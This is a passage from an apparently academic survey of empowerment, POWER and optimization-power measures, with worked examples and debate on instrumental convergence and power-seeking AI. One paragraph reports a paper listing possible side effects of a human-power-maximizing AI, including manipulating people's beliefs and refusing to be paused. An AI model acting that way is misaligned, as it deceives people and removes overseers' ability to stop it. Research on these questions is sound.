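*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) credits this version of empowerment to Philippe Capdepuy, whose thesis on the subject was *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010). *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* applies it to whole trajectories and shows that the result is never smaller than the blind or final-state versions, because a fixed action sequence is one of the policies available to a sighted agent and the final state is part of the trajectory. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues (2025) take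 directed information as the proper starting point, and also use it in reverse, from observations to actions, to measure how much the world shapes the agent.

Letting the agent act on what it observes makes the set of policies to search much larger. The visitor has ten doors to choose from in advance, but ten billion possible rules for choosing a door according to the light. The problem remains finite if the horizon is fixed. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the long-run capacity with feedback of a channel with finitely many internal states exceeds a given number.

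Measuring whole trajectories also makes it easier to score highly for trivial reasons. Without noise, the capacity becomes the logarithm of the number of distinct paths, which is 11.61 bits on the open grid instead of 5.93. Salge and colleagues warn that if the sensor also records every past action, every action sequence produces a different reading wherever the agent is, so empowerment no longer distinguishes situations.

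### Potential and effective empowerment

A hiker on a mountain top can take any of several trails down. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) use this example to distinguish two quantities that researchers often confuse. Potential empowerment is the capacity, which measures what the hiker could do. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular way of behaving produces. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the top and stays there, while one that seeks effective empowerment takes a different trail down each time.

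Ji and colleagues define effective and potential empowerment using skills, which are sighted policies with labels. An agent picks a label at random, follows that policy, and stops at a random time whose average depends on a discount factor. Effective empowerment is the amount of information the state at that time gives about the label. Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of skills could achieve, so the effective empowerment of the skills an agent has learned is a lower bound on it. They say that most large-scale methods that learn skills this way maximize only effective empowerment.

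In Jung and colleagues' example with 100 actions, an agent choosing at random has an effective empowerment of 0.08 bits and a potential empowerment of 1 bit. An agent that always does the same thing has an effective empowerment of zero. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give Daniel Polani's example of a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal. The player could send it almost anywhere, but someone who wants to score has only one real option. Potential empowerment is the better measure of how much of its future an agent can choose, because wanting to score doesn't stop the player from passing.

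### What the agent knows

Wilson and colleagues also distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. Someone holding a television remote with a dead battery may believe they can choose among 64 channels, a subjective empowerment of 6 bits, when their objective empowerment is zero.

The main example is a simulated maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Going left or right traps it there for good, which reduces its empowerment to zero. At the start, left and right look the same to the agent because each is equally likely to lead to cheese. It therefore has only two distinguishable options, going to a side or visiting the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. After visiting the cue, the agent can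 predict a different result for each of its three actions, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This increase comes from the agent knowing more, since the maze hasn't changed and the agent's earlier beliefs about it were accurate.

Klyubin and colleagues show in their 2008 paper that knowing about the starting situation, information they call the context, never lowers an agent's average empowerment. The agent can always act as if it didn't know the context.

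A safe with a four-digit code shows why the distinction matters. Only one of the 10,000 codes opens it, so objective empowerment, which measures what the safe allows, is 1 bit for anyone. A burglar who doesn't know the code and has one attempt is equally likely to succeed with any code, so his own empowerment, which measures what he can choose to bring about, is zero. Wilson and colleagues want a measure of what an agent can actually do given its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but they have no workable definition.

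### Measuring what an outside process does to an agent's choice

The effect of an outside process on an agent's choice is the agent's empowerment in a baseline minus its empowerment when the process acts. In a simple case from the 2005 paper that named empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid and calculated five-step empowerment from each nearby cell.

| World | Empowerment | Largest change from baseline |
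|---|---|---|
| No box (baseline) | 5.93 bits | |
| A box that cannot move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | −0.07 bits |
| A box the agent can push and sense | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | +1.86 bits |
| A box the agent can push but not sense | 5.93 bits | none |

The fixed box blocks some routes, so in the worst position the agent can reach 58 cells instead of 61. The movable box adds options because the agent can reach the same cell with the box in different places. From the best position, it can reach about 220 combinations of agent and box locations. If the agent can't sense the box, being able to push it adds nothing to the count.

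A change in empowerment is different from the constraint that a process puts on the future as a whole. If a wall on the left removes one of the three squares that the player's token can reach in one move, the constraint and the loss of empowerment are both 0.58 bits. If there is no wall and the die determines the move, the constraint is zero, but the player loses all 1.58 bits of empowerment.

A process can also narrow the future without taking away any choice. Suppose a helmsman can steer for either of two bays, each with three berths, and the waves determine which berth the boat reaches. A new breakwater calms the water, so that the boat always reaches the middle berth of the chosen bay. The number of possible berths falls from six to two, a constraint of 1.58 bits, while the helmsman's empowerment stays at 1 bit.

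Some processes end an agent's influence. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, so its empowerment drops to zero. A predator that might catch the agent within the horizon therefore lowers the agent's empowerment even before it is caught.

When the outside process is another agent, its behaviour becomes part of the channel. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge*, which is about a person and a robot, averages over the robot's actions to find how the person's actions affect what happens next. The result therefore depends on how the robot behaves, and a robot that acts unpredictably adds noise. For example, a lift operator who mishears one request in ten reduces a passenger's empowerment from 1 bit to 0.53. An operator who always goes to the opposite floor doesn't reduce it at all, because the passenger can ask for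 the floor they don't want. This figure again assumes knowledge that the agent may not have, since the passenger must have noticed the pattern to use it.

Salge and colleagues describe Capdepuy's work on agents that share a world and each try to maximize their own empowerment. In some of his scenarios, one agent could gain only at the other's expense. In others, the selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment.

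## Does a large choice of futures amount to power?

A large choice of futures amounts to power only if the futures differ in ways that matter to whoever is choosing. Empowerment measures how many differences an agent can make, whether or not they would matter to anyone. Salge and colleagues nevertheless hypothesise that seeking empowerment leads to behaviour that helps with a wide range of goals. This is plausible because an agent that can do many things can probably do the one it turns out to need. Work from late 2026 supports this hypothesis under some conditions and refutes it under others.

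### Empowerment as a radius

Suppose a traveller stands at a junction of four one-way roads, each of which ends in a different village. She can bring about many probability distributions over the villages, for example by choosing one for certain or by tossing a coin between two. Now look for a single distribution q that is as close as possible to all of them. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that the distance from q to the farthest of these distributions is the agent's empowerment:

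E = min over q of [ max over p of D(p‖q) ],

where D is the KL divergence and p ranges over every distribution of later states that the agent can bring about. For the traveller, q gives each village a probability of 1/4, and the farthest distributions are the four certainties, each log₂ 4 = 2 bits away. Once she has taken a road, she can bring about only one distribution, so the radius and her empowerment are both zero.

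The formula also holds when noise makes a plain count impossible. It gives a precise meaning to the older observation that high-empowerment cells tend to be central in a maze, though "central" here refers to access, not position on a map. In one simulation, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid where it could enter some squares only with a key. Under the empowerment-seeking policy, the agent first fetched the key and then went to the middle square.

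A related result explains why doorways have high empowerment. If the traveller picked a road at random and started again from the junction after each miss, she would need four attempts on average to reach a particular village, compared with one if she took the right road. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment equals the average drop in the logarithm of the number of attempts, here log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits. In an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall, the gap in the wall had high empowerment because the agent's choice there decides which half it can reach quickly. With a short horizon, the centre of each half also had high empowerment.

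### Doing well at tasks not yet known

Suppose the traveller reaches the junction before she knows what the villages have to offer. Chance then sets a reward for each village, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and she learns the rewards and takes the best road. A traveller with no choice of road would get zero on average, so her average reward, J, measures what the choice is worth. Ji and colleagues prove that

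J ≥ I / (c √(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the agent's choice of skill and its later state. For skills that achieve the full empowerment, this guarantees a reward of about 0.34 for each bit.

The theorem scales the rewards so that their variance equals the number of states. Splitting every state into two equal halves then leaves J unchanged, which avoids the problem with the vacuum cleaner's bedroom. With four villages, the standard deviation is 2 and the traveller's average reward is 2.06, three times the guaranteed 0.69. This ratio grows with the number of options.

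### Seeking empowerment in a larger world

Exact methods for calculating empowerment work only in small worlds. To avoid this limit, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained two policies together. The first learns a set of labelled skills. A classifier tries to identify a skill's label from the state in which the skill began and a later state. The first policy earns a reward when the classifier is right, and its average reward is a lower bound on the empowerment of the starting state. The second policy uses this bound as its reward, so it learns to go where many distinguishable skills are available. In each training episode, the second policy acts first, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over.

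The method was tested in Crafter, a survival game resembling a simple Minecraft, in which the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its situation and chooses among 17 actions. The agent got no reward from the game. After a billion steps of training, it unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explores without outside rewards. It gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools, and fought or dodged zombies. Early in training, it also built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

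These results depend on which variables count towards empowerment. Ji, Lin and colleagues defined empowerment over the agent's inventory alone, because an agent empowered over its own health would gain from a skill that makes it ill. Many of Crafter's achievements consist of collecting or making items, so this choice already points the agent towards a good score. In a simulated arena with a four-legged robot and a ball, the robot went to the middle and could ignore the ball when all 42 variables counted, but when only the ball's position counted, it went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions.

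### When many options are worth little

One version of the method failed when it included all 42 variables. The classifier learned to recognize skills from tiny changes in the robot's state, so the mutual information was high although the robot did nothing interesting. This can happen in any continuous space. If a crane can set down its load at any of 1,024 distinguishable points within a millimetre of a mark, its operator has 10 bits of empowerment. But if the value of the load's position changes by at most one unit per metre, the best and worst points differ by at most 0.002 units. Ji and colleagues prove that the number of bits can grow to infinity while the difference in value shrinks towards zero.

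The adaptation theorem also assumes that the rewards of all states vary randomly to the same degree. A hospital patient who can choose among 1,024 television channels but has no say in the treatment has 10 bits of empowerment. If only the treatment matters, those bits are worth nothing. Ji and colleagues prove that, for any number of options, some prior over rewards makes the choice among them worthless.

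Even with even-handed rewards and a few separate states, more empowerment can go with less value. Suppose one junction leads reliably to either of two villages. Another leads to three, but each road reaches the intended village only 80% of the time and otherwise ends in one of the other two. The empowerments are 1 bit and 0.66 bits. If each village's reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average rewards are 0.56 and 0.59, so the junction with less empowerment is the better one. (Ji and colleagues use a success rate of 77%, which reverses the order only because they give the rewards a larger spread when there are three villages.)

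### POWER

The quantity J is the best reward an agent can get, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) uses an average of this kind to define power, which it treats as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Its measure, POWER, is the value of a state to an agent that acts optimally, averaged over a prior distribution of reward functions.

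Suppose a path forks. The left branch leads to one final state and the right branch to a choice of three, and each final state has an independent reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average reward is 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right, where it is the average of the highest of three rewards. Each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal for three quarters of all reward functions. Turner and his co-authors prove a general version of this. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) puts it, optimal policies for random rewards tend to move to high-power states in a wide class of environments.

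That paper presents the theorem as a formal statement of instrumental convergence, the thesis that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Survival is the usual example, since a robot can't fetch coffee if it has been destroyed. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that POWER matches intuition in situations where empowerment does not.

The weak point is the prior over rewards. If the three final states on the right are three shades of the same paint, their rewards will hardly differ. If their rewards are identical, POWER is 0.5 on both branches and going right is optimal only half the time. Choosing a prior therefore means deciding which options count as different, which is the same problem the economists had with the red and blue cars.

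In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many final goals. But he argues that without substantial information about an agent's goals, we can't always rank its options by how much power they offer. For example, a rich but housebound person and a poor but mobile person each have options the other lacks. Tarsney finds the claim about power's usefulness more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because an agent that can do nearly everything lacks few options that others have.

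David Thorstad's objection, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is to the conclusions drawn from the theorems. An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it realize its goals, because an agent with several goals won't always sacrifice the others to one of them. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that artificial agents would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. This is not an objection to POWER as a measure, since a person can have a great deal of power and never try to get more. Tarsney's point about ranking, however, does count against measuring power with any single number.

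### The ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead of rewards. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the traveller is in a particular village. For each goal g on a list of possible goals, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried:

C(s, g) = 1 if g holds in state s; otherwise γ times the average of C(s′, g) over the next states s′.

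If the process ends without reaching the goal, C is zero. With the discount γ close to 1, it is simply the probability of success. The person's individual power is then

log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals and ζ is a number above 1.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. The logarithm follows from the axiom that power over independent parts of life should add up. Another axiom is that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, so ζ must exceed 1. With ζ = 1, four goals that each have an even chance of success would give 1 bit, the same as two certain goals. With ζ = 2, the value they consider natural, the four uncertain goals give 0 bits and the two certain ones still give 1. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment.

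The probabilities come from a model of how the person really behaves, including their mistakes and what they don't know. The owner of the safe with the four-digit code can open it or leave it shut, and so has 1 bit of individual power. The burglar with one guess has almost none, although his objective empowerment is the same. If the model of the person is accurate, individual power may be the measure that Wilson and colleagues were missing.

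The measure also requires a list of goals, and its result changes if the list is longer or more finely divided. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from the general goals represented in language models, so that nobody has to find out what a particular person wants.

They intend an AI system to maximize the measure, combined across everyone affected in a way that favours the least powerful. Their earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists possible side effects, including strategically manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. It leaves open whether these would be undesirable, because they would occur only when they increased total human power. But the system calculates that total from its own model of people, and the paper warns that training could produce a convenient and inaccurate model.

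### From attainment to empowerment

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect this measure to empowerment. A person has one of N goals, all equally likely, and a robot shares the surroundings without knowing which. They prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows, so it measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching those states. It can't exceed the directed information from the person's actions to the states, because the goal affects the world only through the actions. The directed information can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum of that quantity over all policies, including the one the person actually follows.

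The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever came about. Suppose no outcome satisfies two goals. If the person attains their goal with an average probability of P, the observer is right at least that often, and an inequality due to Robert Fano limits the uncertainty that can remain. In the simplest case, with no discount and ζ = 1, the result is

floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1), with e = 1 − P,

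where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. (If P is no better than a random guess, the floor is zero.) Raising P raises the floor, so a robot that makes people better at attaining their goals also guarantees a minimum of revelation and of empowerment. More empowerment or revelation guarantees nothing about attainment, as two counterexamples show.

| Situation | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment | Goal attained |
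|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches work, four goals are out of reach | 0 | 0 | 9 bits | never |
| Four goals are within reach, the switches are dead | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits | always |
| Two goals, correct wiring | 0.53 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% of the time |
| Two goals, crossed wiring | 0 | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | never |

In the top two rows, a robot decides whether a person can operate a board of seven switches or move towards one of four goals. The person has three steps. With the board, they can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives them eight options, or 3 bits, per step. With the goals, they can reach one of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment will therefore choose the board, even though the switches have nothing to do with what the person wants. Adding switches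 widens the gap in empowerment without limit.

The bottom two rows describe a single move with two buttons. Each button works 90% of the time, and a failure looks the same whichever button the person pressed. Crossing the wires leaves revelation and empowerment unchanged, since an observer who knows the wiring can still work out the person's goal. But the person always gets the wrong thing. This counterexample assumes that they never notice the crossed wires. If they did, they could press the other button, like the passenger with the contrary lift operator. The board of switches is the more serious case, because no amount of learning would help.

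Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, where a person made one choice among eight actions with five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal and nothing was miswired, so neither counterexample could arise. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, of which 0.497 bits was goal revelation, and the floor was 0.274 bits. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Chance agreement among 50 states would be 2%, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The state with the highest revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Empowerment is therefore a fair stand-in when every outcome is something a person might want, but it becomes unreliable as irrelevant details increase.

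For systems already in use, they derive another lower bound on goal revelation that requires only records of past interactions and also works when goals overlap. Suppose people have ten possible goals, attain the one they are pursuing 80% of the time, and end up satisfying two of the ten on average, intended or not. A goal picked at random would then be satisfied 20% of the time. The lower bound is the KL divergence between these two rates, 1.2 bits. They recommend it only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for a high score would corrupt the measurement.

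### Four requirements

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI system that can only give advice to a person who follows it a fraction ε of the time. That fraction can grow as the person comes to rely on the system. Oberman asks four things of a measure of power in this setting:

- It doesn't depend on a prior over reward functions.
- It reflects the ability to make outcomes different, and not the luck of having good outcomes in store.
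- It is zero when the system's messages have no effect, and equals the power of a system acting directly when the person always complies.
- It yields a single figure for how much the person has lost.

POWER fails both tests because it depends on a prior over reward functions and counts luck as power. For example, the left branch of the fork has a POWER of 0.5 even though it offers no choice. Empowerment passes both tests but doesn't usefully measure the loss, because you can't tell from a drop of 3 bits what the person values but can no longer attain.

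Oberman also considers a ranking without numbers, which amounts to applying Foster's set inclusion to the futures an agent can bring about. This ranking needs no prior, but it leaves many pairs of people unranked, including the housebound rich person and the mobile poor one.

Oberman calls Heitzig and Potham's measure the closest to his own but does not score it on the four requirements. The measure has no prior over rewards, though its list of goals plays a similar role because every goal carries equal weight. It can count luck as power if goals overlap in time. A passenger locked in a train that stops at ten stations counts as attaining the goal of being at each one, which gives nearly 3.3 bits of individual power without any choice. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors avoid this by counting only the first goal that comes about, which gives the passenger 0 bits. To measure a loss of power, one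 can compare a person's individual power before and after a change, but the difference is in bits of attainable goals, and every goal on the list counts equally, including those the person would never pursue.

Oberman's own measure is the value a person can guarantee by their own choices, whatever the system recommends. In his simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a valuable task, worth 1, and an easy one, worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the valuable one. If they follow the system's advice a fraction ε of the time, they can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. The figure is the same even if the system always recommends the valuable task, because the person could not fully resist if it began recommending the easy one.

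This meets the fourth requirement because Oberman assumes that the person has one known utility function, which also makes a prior unnecessary. Heitzig and Potham reject that assumption, arguing that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably identify them. The guaranteed chance of recovery is the better measure of power for a patient who wants to recover, but the power of a child who might grow up to want almost anything is hard to measure without a list of possible goals.

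## Why is a smaller future not proof of optimization?

Under some definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random instead. The lid on a bottle of water then easily counts as optimizing the amount of water left in the bottle. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the lid is only a rigid object made by somebody who wanted the water to stay put.

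Definitions of this kind, which Filan says include those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld, rely on the removed and scrambled baselines. His Go master example also counts against these baselines, but there they give a skilled player too little credit, whereas here they give a piece of plastic too much.

Filan admits that the lid isn't a very strong counterexample. It is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer, and Yudkowsky's definition excludes it for that reason. Filan's own liver is harder to dismiss. It is complicated, and without it he would die and stop earning money, so his bank balance would be much lower. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do differently that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance, and more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with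 digestion.

Filan's underlying worry was that someone might train a neural network to control a machine without realizing that the network itself searches for actions that score well on some measure. That measure might match the trainer's goal during training but depart from it later. Filan would like a definition that people could use to identify such a network from its program alone, without running it.

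### Replies to the bottle cap

One reply is that the lid and the liver both come from optimizers (a manufacturer and evolution), so the definition might identify things that are "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan answered that without the Earth's crust there would be no Holiday Inns, so the crust would count as downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns. Requiring the optimizer to come first excludes the crust, which is older than any hotel. The liver still meets this requirement because evolution came before it, even though evolution didn't select livers for their effect on bank balances.

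An object's origin seems to be the wrong test of whether it is an optimizer. A stone that rolls into the mouth of a spring narrows the water's reachable future just as a manufactured plug does, although nobody put it there. A thermostat has a maker, but that doesn't settle whether the thermostat is itself an optimizer.

Another reply compares the ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that has manufacturing arms and is dedicated to staying on its bottle. The superintelligent cap would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances, including some where people were trying to remove it. A commenter on Alex Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) similarly argues that a bottle cap isn't an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change.

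Counting the disturbances a cap withstands seems to give the right result for the clever cap, which has a sensor and a motor that retightens it, but the result differs only in degree from an ordinary cap's. Out of 100 disturbances, the ordinary cap might withstand 40 and the clever cap 60. A thick steel lid welded to a steel bottle might withstand 90, although it is as inert as the ordinary cap. The scores also depend on which disturbances are on the list.

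Filan wants a definition that refers to a system's internal workings. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves in the direction in which a function rises fastest, and he counts it as an optimization algorithm because he can tell that each step improves the objective a little. One proposal along these lines requires a system to sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect the two so that some quantity tends to increase. The cap fails this test because it senses nothing and has only one way of behaving. The liver does not count as optimizing the bank balance because it responds to the blood and not to the balance. Bubbles in boiling water are a borderline case, since they optimize for low pressure only if one counts them as able to move some other way.

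*Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Altair quotes in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), gives a stricter definition that requires an internal search for possibilities that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This excludes the cap and the liver, but it also excludes evolution, which Altair counts as optimization although it has no target written down anywhere. Looking back on his post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that did what he had asked for. *Defining optimization* also reports that no formal definition is generally accepted.

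### Adding an ordering

Suppose a refrigerator full of vaccines could end the night at any of eight temperatures, all equally likely if nothing controls it. A good thermostat leaves it at one of the two best temperatures, with equal probability. A thermostat wired backwards leaves it at one of the two worst, also with equal probability. Both reduce eight outcomes to two, so both impose a constraint of 2 bits. Distinguishing them requires ranking the outcomes from worst to best.

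Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) combines such an ordering with a count. Take the outcome x that the process achieved and find the probability of doing at least as well by default, that is, without the process. Then

optimization power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

The second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. The best scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. A result so good that chance would match it once in a million tries scores 19.9 bits.

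The good thermostat averages 2.5 bits. The backwards one averages 0.10 bits, which is positive only because the scale starts from the worst outcome. With no thermostat, the refrigerator averages 1.09 bits by chance. Altair therefore expects differences between scores to be more useful than the scores themselves, and suggests comparing a system with the average for its default behaviour. The good thermostat then scores 1.41 bits above the no-thermostat average, and the backwards one scores 0.99 bits below it.

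*Order-theoretic optimization* treats a person's values as just one kind of ordering. Altair's simplest example is a set of space probes that land on a cratered planet and roll to the bottom of the craters. The implied ordering there gives lower positions a higher rank. If we reverse the ordering of the refrigerator's temperatures, the two thermostats swap scores.

An ordering of outcomes also determines which part of the world must end up with fewer possible states. Under reversible physics, this can happen to part of an isolated system but not to the whole. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to the right position releases at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy has not fallen, but the ordering depends only on the switch's position.

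None of this excludes the bottle cap. If we rank every position inside the bottle above every position outside it, and the parcel of water is by default equally likely to be in any cell of the room, the cap scores 9.97 bits, the same as the constraint calculated earlier. The liver also scores about 10 bits if Filan would have had one chance in a thousand of reaching his present bank balance without it.

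The score reflects how rare a result is by default, which may have little to do with how hard it is to achieve. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares finding the number that must be added to another to give a stated total with finding true and false values that make a long logical formula true. One can choose the sizes of the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. The scores are then equal, although a pocket calculator can solve the first problem and nobody knows a method that solves the second efficiently in every case.

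### Using utilities instead of ranks

An ordering of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. A thermostat that always reaches the second best of the eight temperatures scores 2 bits. One that reaches either the best or the worst, with equal probability, averages 1.5 bits. But if the vaccine survives only at the best temperature, the second thermostat is the better choice. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) concludes that ranking agents whose results depend partly on chance requires numerical values for the outcomes, not just an ordering. Altair agrees that choosing between gambles requires such values, but considers this a task for agents and not part of optimization in general.

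Armstrong raises the related problem that a solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better. A commenter replies that this is a fact about the problem being solved. If values run from 0 to 1 and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

Outcomes are usually valued by their utilities. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a measure of optimization shouldn't change if we add the same amount to every utility or multiply them all by the same positive number. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a version of Yudkowsky's measure that meets this condition. Yudkowsky's measure uses the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. The obvious candidate replaces that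 probability with the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from those outcomes.

Suppose the eight temperatures have utilities from 0 to 7. The top two account for 13 of the total 28, so the second-best temperature scores −log₂ (13/28), or 1.11 bits. If we add 100 to every utility, the top two account for 213 of 828, and the same temperature scores 1.96 bits. Multiplying every utility by the same factor doesn't change the score in this version, because the factor cancels, but adding a constant does.

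Measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome solves that problem, but it lets an outcome that can't happen change the score. If someone adds an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, the score for the second best temperature rises from 1.11 bits to 2.00. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* mentions this sensitivity but wrongly concludes that a bad enough outcome makes the score arbitrarily low. In fact, the differences between the other utilities become negligible, and the formula turns back into Yudkowsky's.

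This version also fails in the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, reaching the second best always scores zero, because utility is measured from the worst outcome and the top two therefore account for all of it. The second best should score higher when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is nearly as bad as the worst.

A commenter suggests replacing bits with the number of standard deviations by which the average utility rises above its default. The second best temperature scores 1.09 on this scale. Changing the unit or including impossible outcomes doesn't affect the score, but very unlikely disasters still do. If the default includes a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome with a utility of minus one million, the standard deviation rises from 2.3 to about 1,000, and the score drops to 0.0035.

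### Entropy and a target

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to constraint in a different way. Imagine a code for describing outcomes that uses short words for good outcomes and long words for bad ones. To build it from a utility function u, treat the function as if it were a probability distribution:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the total of 2^u(x) over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to 1. An outcome x then takes log₂ (1/q(x)) bits to describe, which is log₂ Z − u(x), so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the average length of the description. For a process that produces outcomes with the distribution P, this length is

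H(P) + D(P‖q),

the entropy of the outcomes plus their KL divergence from the target distribution q.

If a smaller refrigerator has four possible temperatures with utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the target distribution is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

| Process | Entropy | Divergence from target | Average description |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control, all four equally likely | 2 bits | 0.25 bits | 2.25 bits |
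| Always at the best temperature | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always at one of the worst | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Matches the target distribution exactly | 1.75 bits | 0 bits | 1.75 bits |

The two steady thermostats impose the same constraint, since both remove 2 bits of entropy. They differ only in their divergence, and the bad one's is large enough to make it worse than no control at all. The name "target" is slightly misleading, because a process that matches the target exactly does worse than one that always produces the best outcome. Matching is the right aim only when the entropy is fixed. Wentworth suggests that physics often fixes it, and shows that we can also fix it by changing what we include in the description. If the choice is whether a coin or a die determines the result, we can assume that the coin is always flipped and the die always rolled, and include both in the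 description, so that the total entropy is the same either way.

The decomposition works for any scale of utility, but the number of bits depends on the scale. Doubling all the utilities leaves preferences unchanged but doubles the good thermostat's gain over no control from 1.25 to 2.5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore accepts the equivalence but rejects it as a measure of optimization.

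Commenters also questioned how much narrowing has to do with getting what one wants. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the state of the world, and somebody is content with three quarters of all states, chosen without any pattern. Satisfying them only reduces the 100 bits to 99.58. Wentworth considers this a strength, since such a large target is easy to hit. Another example is a wall of 100 cubby-holes containing ten heavy rocks. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row each select one of about 17 trillion arrangements, a reduction of 44 bits, but filling the top row takes far more lifting. Wentworth replies that the energy could have served other purposes, so a full account has to include the rest of the world. If that is correct, the amount of optimization can't be measured from the state of the wall alone.

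### What would have happened anyway

Yudkowsky's score also depends on the default probabilities. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* says finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". For example, if a room has one chance in 2,048 of being tidy without a tidying robot, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. If a flatmate would have tidied it half the time, the robot scores 1 bit for the same work.

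A poorly chosen default can give a high score to a process that did nothing. Suppose a list of outcomes contains one in which the laws of physics hold and a trillion in which they break in different ways, all equally likely. Any process that ends in the first outcome then scores 40 bits. Altair discusses a more realistic case, a rocket that carries samples back to Earth from another planet. The default could spread the samples evenly through the space between the two planets, or only over the orbits the rocket could reach from its launch site with the energy in its fuel. The more we assume about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is and the lower it scores. Altair accepts this and says the score is relative to what one wants to measure against.

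The objection is correct that the optimization score depends on the chosen default as well as the process, but constraint depends on a baseline just as much. Some comparisons hold for any default. If two processes each lead to a single certain outcome, the one with the better outcome never scores lower. When chance is involved, the default can change which process scores higher. Suppose there are three outcomes, and one process always produces the middle one while another produces the best or the worst with equal chances. If all three are equally likely by default, the first process scores 0.58 bits and the second 0.79. If the default probabilities are 45% for the best, 5% for the middle and 50% for the worst, the first scores 1 bit and the second 0.58.

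### Calling whatever happened the goal

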